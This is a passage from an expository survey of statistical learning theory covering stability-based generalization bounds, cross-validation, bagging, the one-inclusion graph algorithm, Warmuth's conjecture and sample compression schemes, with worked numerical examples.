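In return the tail becomes exponential. Replacing one example moves the risk by at most γ and the training error by at most γ + 1/n, so their difference moves by at most c = 2γ + 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality says that a function of n independent variables, each able to move it by at most c, exceeds its mean by c√(n log(1/δ)/2) with probability at most δ. (Logarithms here are natural.) The mean is itself at most γ. Feldman and Vondrák quote the 2002 result in the form

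R(S) − training error ≤ (4γ + 1/n)·√(n log(1/δ)/2) + 2γ, with probability at least 1−δ.

At n = 10,000 and γ = 1/n, the exponential bound is 0.09 for δ = 0.001 and 0.13 for δ = 0.000001. The best second-moment bound for the same learner, combined with Chebyshev's inequality, gives 0.45 and 14. Reducing δ by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies the Chebyshev bound by about 32 and the exponential bound by only 1.4.

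The same method works for leave-one-out. Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, proved a bound for K-fold cross-validation, which splits the sample into K equal blocks and tests on each block after training on the others. Setting K = n gives leave-one-out. If deleting a point from a sample of size t changes the loss by at most C/t, and the loss is at most L, then with probability at least 1−2δ the leave-one-out error is within about

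C/n + (4C + 2L)·√(log(1/δ)/(2n))

of the risk. With C = L = 1, n = 10,000 and a total failure probability of 0.001, that is 0.12.

With fewer folds, the first term becomes C·log(K/(K−1)), which does not shrink as n grows. For five folds, it is 0.22C. Aghbalou and colleagues showed that a persistent error like this can occur by building a ridge regression problem whose penalty weakens as n grows. Each extra training example lowers the loss slightly, by at most 2/n. Training on four fifths of the data misses n/5 of these reductions, whereas leave-one-out misses only one. The five-fold error therefore exceeds the risk by about 0.4 on average, for losses that range up to 10 and samples of up to 22,000. This result is compatible with Cornec's recommendation to prefer leave-one-out to other forms of cross-validation when the learner has a strong enough stability property and n is large.

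### When stability is only 1/√n

The 2002 bound is good when γ is about 1/n, but many learners are less stable than that. For convex problems, a common method is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the training loss. For losses with slope at most 1, Feldman and Vondrák give the resulting stability as roughly 4/(λn). A stronger penalty makes the learner more stable but also pulls it away from the best solution, by an amount of order λ. The two effects balance near λ = 1/√n, where γ is also of order 1/√n. Stochastic gradient descent can also give γ of order 1/√n. For smooth convex losses with slope at most σ, its stability is at most 2σ²/n times the sum of its step sizes, so 10,000 steps of size 0.01 on 10,000 examples give a bound of 0.02 when σ = 1.

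For γ = 1/√n, the 2002 bound is vacuous because the term γ√n equals 1. The looseness comes from how the proof treats the n terms of the gap. Bousquet and colleagues observe that it would give the same bound if the sample-dependent parts of all the terms were the same random variable. In fact, any two of these parts have correlation of order γ², as the pair calculation shows.

In 2018, Feldman and Vondrák bounded the mean squared gap by 16γ² + 2/n, where the earlier bound was 6γ + 1/(2n). At n = 10,000 and γ = 0.01, the square root of the bound falls from 0.25 to 0.042. They had to work with squares because the gap can be negative. Its mean can therefore be near zero even when there are large errors in both directions, and Markov's inequality does not apply to it.

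Their tail bound in the same paper uses a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to release results that barely depend on any one person's data. The proof takes about 1/δ independent samples, trains a predictor on each, and selects a predictor whose gap is nearly the largest. If the selection is randomized so that no single example affects it much, the selected predictor is still stable, so its expected gap is small. The largest of the 1/δ gaps is therefore small on average, which limits how often any one gap can be large. The resulting bound replaces γ√n with √γ.

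A year later, *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) gave a more direct argument. It holds most of the sample fixed and lets only n′ examples vary. McDiarmid's inequality then gives a bound on the gap of order γ√n′ + 1/√n′, which at γ = 0.01 is about 1.01 for n′ = 10,000 and 0.2 for n′ = 100. Applying this reduction recursively, while trimming extreme values at each level, makes the dependence on γ linear up to logarithmic factors. The result settled a conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues that penalized convex learning has small excess risk with high probability as well as on average.

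Bousquet and colleagues replaced the recursion with a short argument. They group the examples into blocks of one, two, four and so on, and average out one block size at a time, which takes 14 levels for ten thousand examples. Each level adds about γ log(1/δ) to the bound, so summing over the levels introduces a factor of log n. They asked whether this factor could be removed, and *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) removed it. Its proof reduces the problem to random signs and bounds an exponential moment in one step, so there are no levels to add up.

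The table gives the successive bounds at n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, for losses between 0 and 1. A bound above 1 is uninformative.

| Bound | Order of the gap | With constants set to 1 | With constants as proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | (γ√n + 1/√n)·√log(1/δ) | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | (√γ + 1/√n)·√log(1/δ) | 0.29 | 3.4 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ·log n·log(n/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 1.5 | unspecified |
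| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ·log n·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.66 | unspecified |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ·log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) | 0.10 | 8.1 |

The third column shows how the rates have improved, but the fourth shows that none of the explicit tail bounds is informative at this sample size. At δ = 0.05, the plain second-moment bound with Chebyshev's inequality gives 0.19, while the 2026 bound gives 4.6. When γ = 1/√n, the 2026 bound is tighter than Chebyshev only for δ below about 1 in 80,000, and at that δ both bounds drop below 1 only with about 1.4 million examples.

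The rate in the 2026 bound cannot be improved, though. Even a predictor that ignores its data has a training error that fluctuates by 1/√n. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, constructed learners whose gap is of order γ + 1/√n with constant probability, which left the dependence on δ open. Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, settled this with a regression learner whose gap is of order γ log(1/δ) + √(log(1/δ)/n) at every confidence level down to δ = e^(−cn), for a fixed constant c.

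Dewasurendra's construction gives each example an enormous number of random ±1 features. The learner uses a feature only when its sum over the sample comes close to a very high threshold, and then phases it in gradually. One example changes any sum by at most 2, so the predictor stays stable. On a rare sample, a single feature crosses the threshold, the learner relies on it, and the training error underestimates the risk. The example therefore proves that uniform stability cannot give a better *estimate* of the risk in general. It does not exhibit a heavy tail in the risk itself, which is the same on every sample.

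Bousquet and colleagues note that their stability analysis has an analogue for the leave-one-out error, if the definition of stability excludes test points that belong to the training sample. So if a uniformly stable learner makes at most M leave-one-out mistakes on any sample, its risk is at most M/n plus a term with a light tail, and the every-sample reading of the 1974 question has a positive answer for such a learner. But the extra term is never smaller than about 1/√n, so the bound loses the sharp M/n rate. With 25 mistakes on 10,000 examples, M/n is 0.0025, while √(log(1/δ)/n) at δ = 0.001 is 0.026, about ten times as large.

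Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, pointed out that every high-probability bound on the gap has this floor, and avoided it by bounding the excess risk directly. They assume a *Bernstein condition*, which requires the variance of the difference between a predictor's losses and those of the best predictor to be at most a constant times the excess risk. A predictor with nearly the best possible risk therefore has losses close to the best predictor's, and most of the sampling noise cancels when the two are compared. The excess risk is then of order (log n)/n with high probability. At n = 10,000, this is about 0.0009, compared with 0.01 for 1/√n. *Stability and Sharper Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate Õ(1/n²)* (2024) improves the rate to about 1/n² for empirical risk minimization and gradient methods by applying stability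 to the gradients of the loss.

### One deletion can flip a label

None of this helps a classifier judged by 0–1 loss. Replacing one training example changes the loss at any point by either 0 or 1, so if a deterministic classifier is uniformly stable with γ below 1, the loss can't change at all. Any sample can be turned into another by replacing its examples one at a time, so the learner makes the same mistakes whatever data it sees, which means it learns nothing.

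The maximum-margin separator shows how severe a requirement uniform stability is. Deleting a support vector usually tilts the boundary slightly, so some point near the boundary changes sides. A new example may almost never fall there, but uniform stability limits the change in loss at every point, however unlikely.

Researchers have two standard ways around this. One is to compute the loss from the classifier's score, before the score is converted to a label. For example, Aghbalou and colleagues list the support vector machine with a soft-margin loss among the learners with stability C/n. The other is to randomize the label and use the probability of a mistake as the loss. Both change the problem. A bound on the score's loss limits the number of mistakes only if few examples have scores near zero, and a randomized classifier makes some mistakes that its deterministic version would avoid.

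### Squares, unbounded data and bagging

In 2011, Kale and colleagues proposed *mean-square stability*, a condition between the average condition of 1979 and the worst-case condition of 2002. It limits the mean square of the loss change, which is s² in the expansion above. They used it to study K-fold cross-validation. If the K test blocks gave independent estimates, averaging them would divide the variance by K. The estimates are dependent because they share training data, but the pair terms that express this dependence are small when s² is small. Aghbalou and colleagues credit Kale and colleagues with showing that the variance is much smaller than for a single split.

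The gain over hypothesis stability is large when the loss changes by small amounts. If it changes by 0.01 everywhere, then β = 0.01 and s² = 0.0001. There is no gain for 0–1 loss, because the absolute change is always 0 or 1, and squaring leaves both values unchanged.

In penalized regression, one can bound these terms even with more features than examples. Rahnama Rad, Zhou and Maleki (2020), in *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error…*, proved that the mean squared gap is at most a constant divided by n when the number of features grows in proportion to n. The constant depends on the slope of the loss, the scale of the features and the curvature that the penalty provides. In their simulation with 500 examples and 2,000 features, three-, five- and seven-fold cross-validation overestimated the error, less so with more folds, and leave-one-out came close to the true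 value. Their theorem bounds a second moment, so by itself it yields the 1/√δ tail.

McDiarmid's inequality requires a limit on how much one example can change the result, but with unbounded data, such as Gaussian measurements, a single outlier can have an arbitrarily large effect. In *Concentration inequalities for leave-one-out cross-validation*, Avelin and Viitasaari (2022) instead limit the gradient, the rate at which the loss at a fixed test point changes as the training data change. They allow it to be as large as δ₁ + δ₂‖D‖, where ‖D‖ is the length of the whole data vector. They also assume that the data distribution satisfies a *logarithmic Sobolev inequality*, as Gaussians and many similar distributions do. This inequality guarantees that a function with a small gradient stays close to its mean with high probability.

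The variance of the fitted loss is then of order δ₁² + nδ₂², because ‖D‖ is typically about √n. When the predictor is the sample mean and the loss is squared error, δ₁ is about 1/√n and δ₂ about 1/n, so both terms are of order 1/n. The method gives exponential tails for some unbounded losses, which the 2002 theorem excludes. However, it requires an assumption on the distribution and cannot handle 0–1 loss, which has no useful gradient. In 2026 Qianqian Lei and colleagues also dropped the assumption of bounded changes. According to Dewasurendra, they assume only finite moments and obtain tails that are partly Gaussian and partly polynomial.

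All these theorems require someone to check that a given learner is stable. *Bagging*, which Breiman introduced in 1996, makes the learner stable instead. It trains a base learner on many random subsets ("bags") of the sample and averages the predictions. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that this works for every base learner with bounded output, on every data set, with no assumption about where the data came from. If each bag contains a share p of the sample, then the fraction δ of examples whose deletion moves a given prediction by more than ε satisfies, up to a constant,

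δε² ≤ (1/n)·p/(1−p).

Here δ is a fraction of examples, not a failure probability. The proof is short if each example enters a bag independently with probability p and we average over all possible bags. We assume the predictions lie between 0 and 1.

1. Deleting example i amounts to averaging only over the bags that lack it. The prediction therefore changes by the covariance between a bag's prediction and the indicator "i is in the bag", divided by 1−p.
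2. The n indicators are independent, so the squares of their correlations with the bag's prediction add up to at most 1. One prediction cannot depend strongly on thousands of unrelated coin flips.
3. The variance of the bag's prediction is at most 1/4 and that of each indicator is p(1−p). Substituting these, the squared changes from all n deletions sum to at most p/(4(1−p)).

With p = 1/2, the sum of the squared changes is at most 1/4, whatever the sample size. Out of 10,000 examples, at most 25 can move the prediction by more than 0.1. The average squared change is at most 1/(4n). If we score predictions by their absolute distance from the label, s² is therefore about 1/(4n), and the mean squared gap between leave-one-out error and risk is at most about 1.5/n. For 10,000 examples, the root-mean-square gap is at most about 0.012.

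Smaller bags also give uniform stability. Any given example appears in only a share p of the bags, so deleting it changes the average by at most p. With n = 10,000, bags of about 100 examples have p = 0.01 = 1/√n, which is in the range that the bounds of 2018 to 2026 were designed for. The drawback is that each base predictor is trained on only about 100 examples.

Bagging stabilizes even the parity learner. Unless the sample has no 1s, half of the bags contain an odd number of them, so the averaged prediction is 1/2 everywhere, and both the leave-one-out error and the risk are 1/2. The leave-one-out estimate is now exact, though the predictor is still useless. Stability makes a learner's error easier to estimate, but whether that error is small depends on the base learner.

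The old difficulty also returns when we round the averaged score at one half to get a label, because a move from 0.501 to 0.499 can turn a correct label into a mistake. The theorem of Soloff and colleagues limits how far scores move, but not how many of them lie close to the threshold. Larsen nevertheless proved in 2023, without using this kind of stability, that bagging with a majority vote is an optimal classifier in the realizable setting.

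## The one-inclusion graph and Warmuth's conjecture, 1988 to 2004

We can use the stability theorems to judge how far to trust an existing learner's leave-one-out error. In *Predicting {0,1}-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points*, Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth (1988) instead designed a classifier to limit its leave-one-out mistakes. For any class of VC dimension d, their method makes at most d such mistakes on any realizable sample, however large. It works directly with 0–1 loss, where uniform stability arguments fail, and the proof requires no assumptions about margins or the data distribution.

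### A graph of labelings

Their learner receives n labeled points and one unlabeled point, and must predict its label. We call the n+1 points x₁, …, xₙ₊₁ and suppose for now that they are all different. The class can label them in only finitely many ways, and we write each labeling as a string of zeros and ones.

The *one-inclusion graph* has one vertex for each labeling that some rule in the class produces. An edge joins two labelings if they differ at exactly one point. The name comes from treating a labeling as the set of points it labels 1, so that each edge joins a set to one that includes a single extra point. For the botanist's intervals and three temperatures, the graph has seven vertices, because an interval can produce every string except 101. All eight strings would form the corners of a cube with 12 edges, and removing 101 removes three of those edges, so the graph has nine.

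An *orientation* gives every edge a direction, and the *out-degree* of a vertex is the number of edges that leave it. The learner chooses the orientation using only the points, not their labels.

1. Find the vertices that agree with the n visible labels. There is at least one, because the true labeling is a vertex. There are at most two, because they can differ only at the unlabeled point.
2. If there is one such vertex, predict the label it gives to that point.
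3. If there are two, an edge joins them. Predict the label given by the vertex that the edge points to.

To count the leave-one-out mistakes, let v be the true labeling and hide the label of xᵢ. If v is the only vertex that agrees with the other labels, the prediction is right. Otherwise there is a second vertex w, which differs from v only at xᵢ, and the prediction is wrong exactly when the edge between them is directed from v to w. Each edge at v corresponds to one hidden point. Hiding a label does not change the set of points, so the learner uses the same graph and the same orientation in all n+1 rounds. The number of leave-one-out mistakes on v is therefore the out-degree of v.

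Any deterministic rule makes at least one mistake per edge. When xᵢ is hidden, v and w look identical, so the rule makes the same prediction for both and is wrong on one of them. The average number of mistakes per vertex is therefore at least the number of edges divided by the number of vertices, a ratio known as the *density* of the graph. For intervals and 100 temperatures there are 10,000 edges and 5,051 vertices, so the average is at least 10,000/5,051, or about 1.98. Since the number of mistakes on each labeling is a whole number, every deterministic rule makes at least two mistakes on some labeling. The smallest-interval learner never makes more than two, so no deterministic rule has a better worst case.

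### Three points and a star

The class of rules that are 1 on at most one point has VC dimension 1, since no rule labels two points 1. On three points a, b and c, the possible labelings are 000, 100, 010 and 001. The one-inclusion graph is a star with 000 at the center and one edge to each of the others.

Each outer vertex has a single edge, so its out-degree is at most 1 in any orientation. The center's out-degree is at most 1 if no more than one edge points outward. Suppose the edge between 000 and 010 points to 010 and the other two edges point to 000. The learner then predicts 1 for b if it sees 0 at a and c, but it predicts 0 for a or c when the other two labels are 0.

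| True labeling | Prediction for a when hidden | Prediction for b when hidden | Prediction for c when hidden | Mistakes | Out-degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1 | 1 |

The three edges cause three mistakes in total. Pointing every edge to the center would also cause three, all on the outer labelings. If the true labeling is 000, that orientation makes no mistakes, while the one in the table makes one. Both satisfy the limit of d = 1, so the limit alone does not determine which to use.

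A randomized learner can spread the mistakes evenly. *Understanding Generalization via Leave-One-Out Conditional Mutual Information* describes a version in which each edge has a probability of predicting either end instead of a direction. If the learner predicts 1 with probability 1/4 whenever the two visible labels are 0, it makes 3/4 of a mistake on average for each of the four labelings. This equals the density, so no rule can have a smaller worst case.

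### Why a good orientation exists

For a general class, we need an orientation in which no out-degree exceeds d. We first show that the graph has few edges, and then choose their directions to spread the out-degrees evenly across the vertices.

Haussler and colleagues originally proved by induction that the density is at most d. In 1995, Haussler found a neater argument, which Chepoi, Labourel and Ratel retell in *On density of subgraphs of halved cubes* (2017). The argument uses *shifting*. Shifting at a point x changes the 1 at x to a 0 in each labeling that has one, unless the result is already in the collection. Shifting has three useful properties.

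- The number of labelings stays the same, because no two of them ever become equal.
- The number of edges does not fall. Let A₀ be the set of strings on the other points that occur with a 0 at x, and A₁ the set of those that occur with a 1. Shifting replaces these sets by A₀ ∪ A₁ and A₀ ∩ A₁. Edges that change the label of x correspond to strings in A₀ ∩ A₁, so their number is unchanged. An edge inside only one of the two sets survives in the union, while an edge inside both survives in the union and in the intersection.
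- The VC dimension does not rise. Suppose the shifted collection labels some set of points in every way. If x is not in the set, the original collection did too, because shifting changes no other labels. If x is in the set, every labeling that still has a 1 at x comes from A₀ ∩ A₁, so the original collection contained it with both labels at x.

Now shift at one point after another until nothing changes. The process must stop, because every change removes a 1. In the final collection, turning any 1 into a 0 gives another labeling in the collection. A labeling with k ones therefore comes with all 2ᵏ patterns on those k points, which means k ≤ d. If we count each edge at the end with the extra 1, a labeling with k ones receives k edges. So there are at most d times as many edges as vertices. (Chepoi and colleagues finish by removing a labeling with the most ones, which takes away at most d edges,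 and repeating.)

For intervals on three temperatures, a single shift at the middle point turns 111 into the missing 101 and changes nothing else. The class then contains all strings with at most two ones. If we count each edge from the endpoint with more ones, the three strings with one 1 contribute 3 edges and the three with two ones contribute 6. The total is 9, the same as before the shift.

The density must be low in every subset of the vertices, since a few vertices could share a dense cluster of edges even if the overall density is low. Any subset W of the labelings also has VC dimension at most d, so the same argument limits the edges inside W to d|W|. Now we give each vertex d slots and try to assign every edge to a slot at one of its two ends, with no slot used twice. By Hall's marriage theorem, this is possible if every set of edges has at least as many slots available as it has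 edges. If W is the set of vertices touched by a set of edges, there are d|W| slots available and at most d|W| edges, so the condition holds. If we then direct each edge away from the vertex whose slot it fills, at most d edges leave any vertex.

The original proof of this step used a network flow, and Aden-Ali and colleagues give a version for classes with more than two labels, where one edge can join several labelings. The flow argument can also be used to compute the orientation, but only if the graph is small enough to write down. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the graph can have about 3 × 10³³ vertices, so the algorithm is more useful in proofs than in practice unless the class has some convenient structure.

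The identity between expected leave-one-out error and expected risk now gives

E R(S) ≤ d/(n+1)

for every distribution in the realizable setting. Repeated points cause no difficulty. If the hidden point also appears with a visible label, the learner copies that label, and otherwise it uses the graph on the distinct points.

To predict on every input, the learner builds a separate graph for each new point x. The resulting predictor may lie outside the class. If the class consists of the rules that are 1 on at most one point, a sample labeled entirely 0 can lead to a predictor that outputs 1 on many unseen points, because each of those points has its own graph and its own outward edge.

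### How sharp the average is

An example shows that no learner can have an expected risk of smaller order than d/n for every distribution. Take d points that the class can label in every way. Give d−1 of them probability 1/n each, put the remaining probability on the last one, and choose the labels by coin flips. The sample misses any given rare point with probability about 0.37, and the learner then has to guess its label, so the expected risk is at least about 0.18(d−1)/n.

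This leaves a gap of a factor of about five. Li, Long and Srinivasan (2001) closed it in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is Near-Optimal for the Prediction Model of Learning*, proving that the bound of Haussler and colleagues on expected risk in terms of d and n is optimal to within a factor of 1 + o(1).

Some applications need only a bound on expected error, however heavy the tail. *When are epsilon-nets small?* (Kupavskii and Zhivotovskiy, 2017) uses such a bound to give a short proof of Haussler's packing lemma. The lemma limits the size N of any set of rules from a class of VC dimension d in which every two rules disagree on a fresh point with probability at least ε.

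1. Take n = 2d/(εδ) examples. By Markov's inequality, the one-inclusion predictor has risk below ε/2 with probability at least 1−δ, whichever of the N rules is true.
2. Two rules that give the sample the same labels lead to the same predictor. It can't be within ε/2 of both, since they are at least ε apart. So for a given sample, the learner succeeds for at most as many rules as there are labelings of the sample.
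3. The number of labelings is at most (en/d)ᵈ, by a standard result known as Sauer's lemma. Averaging over samples gives (1−δ)N ≤ (2e/(εδ))ᵈ.

Setting δ = d/(d+1) yields N ≤ e(d+1)(2e/ε)ᵈ. For d = 10, the learner may then fail on ten samples out of eleven, but the proof still works because it needs the right number of examples and hardly any confidence. Replacing the one-inclusion predictor with an empirical risk minimizer and using its standard bound would introduce an extra power of log(1/ε).

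The 2022 paper on *leave-one-out conditional mutual information* obtained nearly the same bound on expected error with a different argument. A learner draws n+1 examples and trains on all but one, which is chosen uniformly at random. If U is the position of the held-out example and L is the list of the trained learner's losses on all n+1 examples, the leave-one-out conditional mutual information measures how much L reveals about U to someone who already knows the n+1 examples. It is at most log(n+1), the uncertainty about a position chosen from n+1 equally likely ones.

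Suppose the learner fits its training data perfectly, as the one-inclusion algorithm does. A loss of 1 can then occur only at the hidden example, so its position determines U. Such a loss occurs with probability E R(S), so the information is at least E R(S) · log(n+1). Any upper bound on the information, divided by log(n+1), is therefore an upper bound on the expected risk.

The bound loses some precision because the absence of a mistake can also be informative. In the star example with true labeling 000, the learner makes a mistake only if b is hidden, so a list without mistakes rules out b. The information is 0.64, and dividing it by log 3 gives 0.58, while the leave-one-out error is 1/3. For the one-inclusion algorithm in general, the paper bounds the information by d(2 log(n+1) + 1)/(n+1), which gives an expected risk of at most about 2d/(n+1). With d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.0021,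 compared with 0.0010 from the direct argument.

This settled Steinke and Zakynthinou's open question of whether information-theoretic methods could match the optimal expected rate. Their earlier form of conditional mutual information had produced bounds with an extra factor of log n. But the new analysis gives no information about the tail. For 0–1 loss and learners that fit their training data, the version of its information measure without conditioning on the examples equals E R(S) · log(n+1), so at a given sample size it depends only on the mean risk.

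### The price of one more logarithm

Auer and Ortner showed in 2007 that the standard high-probability bound for empirical risk minimizers is tight for some of these learners, so a better proof could not remove the extra factor of log(n/d) for all of them. Simon (2015) notes this result in *An Almost Optimal PAC Algorithm*.

The rules that are 1 on at most one point again provide an example. Let the inputs be uniform on 1,600 points, let every true label be 0, and draw 10,000 examples. On average the sample misses about three points, and with probability about 0.95 it misses at least one. A worst-case empirical risk minimizer then returns the rule that is 1 on a missed point. This rule makes no errors on the sample but has risk 1/1,600. The expected risk is about 0.0006, six times the one-inclusion bound of 1/10,001. With n examples and a number of points of order n/log n, the ratio grows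 like log n.

No learner can avoid the other term, log(1/δ)/n. Suppose two rules agree on one point and disagree on another, and the second point has probability log(1/δ)/n. All n examples miss the second point with probability about δ. The learner then cannot tell the rules apart, and for one of them it is wrong at that point at least half the time. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant combined the two obstacles in a lower bound, which is quoted in Darnstädt's *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (2014). In terms of risk, their bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/n, the optimal rate given earlier. The first proof that a learner can reach this rate came in Hanneke's *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015).

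The table compares the three high-probability rates for d = 10 and n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

| Guarantee | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-inclusion graph with Markov's inequality, d/((n+1)δ) | 0.0050 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| Empirical risk minimizer, (d/n)·log(n/d) + log(1/δ)/n | 0.0071 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
| Optimal order | 0.0012 | 0.0013 | 0.0017 |

At δ = 0.001 the Markov bound is about 1, so it is vacuous, while the optimal order is about 0.0017. The one-inclusion guarantee is better than the empirical risk minimizer's only if we accept a failure probability above about 0.14. We would need about 5.9 million examples instead of 10,000 to bring the Markov bound down to 0.0017 at δ = 0.001.

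Haussler and colleagues could improve the tail bound from Markov's inequality by running the one-inclusion graph algorithm on separate parts of the sample and choosing among the results, but the new bound multiplied d/n by log(1/δ) instead of adding log(1/δ)/n to it.

### Warmuth's conjecture

To reduce the risk to ε with probability at least 1−δ, empirical risk minimizers need at most order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε examples, while the lower bound is of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε. In *The Optimal PAC Algorithm*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory, Warmuth (2004) conjectured that the one-inclusion graph algorithm removes the factor log(1/ε).

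The second half of this conjecture can be read in more than one way, because a graph usually has many orientations with small out-degree. Aden-Ali and colleagues state it as requiring the optimal rate for *every* choice of orientations whose out-degrees are at most a constant times d. A weaker version would require only that each class have some choice that achieves the rate. Under the stronger version, the limit on leave-one-out mistakes would have to be enough on its own to control the tail. For this family of algorithms, the answer to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1974 question, in its every-sample reading, would then be yes.

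There were good reasons to believe the conjecture. The algorithm's expected risk was already free of the logarithm, so learning from n examples did not inherently require it. Li, Long and Srinivasan had shown that even the constant in the expected-risk bound was right, which according to Aden-Ali and colleagues was one of Warmuth's motivations. A proof of the conjecture might therefore have given a high-probability bound with a small constant, whereas Hanneke's later solution had a relatively large one. The loss is also bounded, and for bounded losses concentration inequalities often turn a good bound on the average into a good high-probability bound.

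The botanist's learner provides further evidence. If every edge in the graph for intervals points toward the labeling with fewer ones, the learner predicts 0 whenever the hidden point could be either inside or outside the interval, as the smallest-interval rule does. At most two edges leave any labeling, one for each end of the interval.

The same construction works for any *intersection-closed* class, meaning that the intersection of two sets in the class is also in the class. Axis-aligned rectangles are another example. The *closure algorithm* predicts 1 on the smallest set in the class that contains every training point labeled 1, and Warmuth observed that it corresponds to a particular family of orientations of the one-inclusion graph. Several later papers studied its high-probability risk, and it achieves the optimal rate. So for these classes, at least one version of the one-inclusion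 graph algorithm behaves as Warmuth expected.

But as the sample grows, the closure algorithm's set of positive predictions never shrinks and never extends beyond the true set. This makes its predictions at different test points consistent with one another. The definition of the one-inclusion graph algorithm does not require such consistency. The algorithm chooses an orientation separately for each set of n+1 points, and the leave-one-out argument applies to one such set at a time.

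The risk on a particular training sample S depends on many graphs, because each possible test point x gives a different graph on S and x together. For the rules that are 1 on at most one point, suppose every label in S is 0. Each graph can have at most one edge that leaves the all-zero labeling. If that edge leads to the labeling with a 1 at x, the predictor trained on S outputs 1 at x. The out-degree limit allows this for one hidden point in each graph, but it does not limit how often that point is x as x varies and S stays fixed. The average risk over all samples must still be small, but a few samples could have much higher risk than the average. In 2022 Aden-Ali and colleagues found orientations for which this happens, which refuted the stronger form of the conjecture.

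## A partial yes: learners that depend on few points, 2017 to 2021

The closure algorithm makes consistent predictions because a few training points determine its entire predictor. In the botanist's case, these are the coldest and warmest of the seeds that germinated, so with 99 seeds the botanist could discard the other 97 and still draw the same interval. Between 2017 and 2021, a series of papers showed that in the realizable setting, such dependence on few points is enough to turn a leave-one-out bound into a high-probability bound of the optimal order.

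### Keeping k points

A *sample compression scheme*, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986, has two parts. The first selects at most k examples, the *kept points*, from the training sample. The second builds a predictor from the kept points alone, and this predictor must label the whole training sample correctly. The number k is the *size* of the scheme. The scheme is *stable* if deleting any examples other than the kept points from the training sample leaves the predictor unchanged.

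Not every scheme is stable. One example is a scheme for rules that are 1 on at most one point, with the points numbered from 1 to 1,600. If the sample contains a point labeled 1, the scheme keeps that point. Otherwise, it keeps some point x labeled 0 and rebuilds the rule that is 1 only at x+1 (or nowhere, if x is 1,600). This works as long as x+1 is not in the sample, which leaves a choice of x.

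- Keep the largest number in the sample. Deleting other points does not change which one is largest, so this scheme is stable.
- Keep the smallest number whose successor is missing from the sample. Deleting a smaller number can open an earlier gap, so this scheme is unstable.

Suppose every true label is 0 and the sample has 10,000 uniform draws. The unstable scheme has an expected risk of about 0.0006, as bad as the worst-case empirical risk minimizer in the same example. The stable scheme errs only if the sample doesn't contain the number 1,600, which happens about once in 500 samples, and its expected risk is about 0.000001. Both schemes have size 1 and rebuild the rule in the same way.

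### Hiding one point, then several

Chervonenkis's 1966 argument works for any stable scheme, with kept points in place of support vectors. Hiding an example the scheme did not keep leaves the predictor unchanged, so only the kept points can cause leave-one-out mistakes. A stable scheme of size k therefore makes at most k such mistakes, and E R(S) ≤ k/(n+1). The unstable scheme above violates this bound.

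To bound the tail of the risk, Zhivotovskiy (2017) held out q points at once in *Optimal learning via local entropies and sample compression*. Given the training sample, R(S)^q is the probability that the predictor mislabels all of q fresh examples. By exchangeability, the mean of R(S)^q is the probability that it mislabels all q held-out points when we choose them at random from n+q points. The proof counts the held-out sets that can be entirely mislabeled.

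1. Suppose the learner mislabels all q hidden points. Then at least one of them is a kept point of the full list. Otherwise the learner would output the same predictor as it does on the full list, which makes no mistakes there.
2. Remove that point and run the scheme on the remaining n+q−1. By the same reasoning, one of the remaining hidden points is a kept point of this shorter list.
3. After q rounds, we have identified the hidden set by q choices, each from at most k options. So there are at most k^q bad sets, out of at least (n/q)^q possible ones.

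Applying Markov's inequality to R(S)^q gives P(R(S) ≥ ε) ≤ (kq/(εn))^q. If q is ln(1/δ) rounded up and ε = e·kq/n, the right side is e^(−q), which is at most δ. The risk therefore exceeds about e·k·ln(1/δ)/n with probability at most δ. This bound has the same form as the one Haussler and colleagues got by splitting the sample, but it applies to the original learner. The factor ln(1/δ) still multiplies k instead of appearing in a separate term.

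### The block proof

*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) separated the two terms with a shorter argument that hides half the sample.

1. Cut the sample into 2k blocks of equal size by position, without looking at the data.
2. The kept points lie in at most k of these blocks. Choose k blocks that contain them all.
3. By stability, training on the chosen blocks gives the same predictor as training on the whole sample. That predictor is correct on the whole sample, so it is correct on the n/2 examples outside the chosen blocks.
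4. For any k blocks fixed in advance, the predictor trained on them is independent of the other n/2 examples. If its risk exceeds ε, it labels all of those examples correctly with probability at most (1−ε)^(n/2) ≤ e^(−εn/2).
5. The right choice of blocks depends on the data, but there are fewer than 4ᵏ choices. The probability that the risk exceeds ε is therefore at most 4ᵏe^(−εn/2).

Setting this equal to δ gives, with probability at least 1−δ,

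R(S) ≤ (2/n)·(k ln 4 + ln(1/δ)).

When 2k does not divide n, the blocks are slightly unequal, so the published theorem has 2/(n−2k) in place of 2/n and requires n > 2k. For k = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, both versions give about 0.0042.

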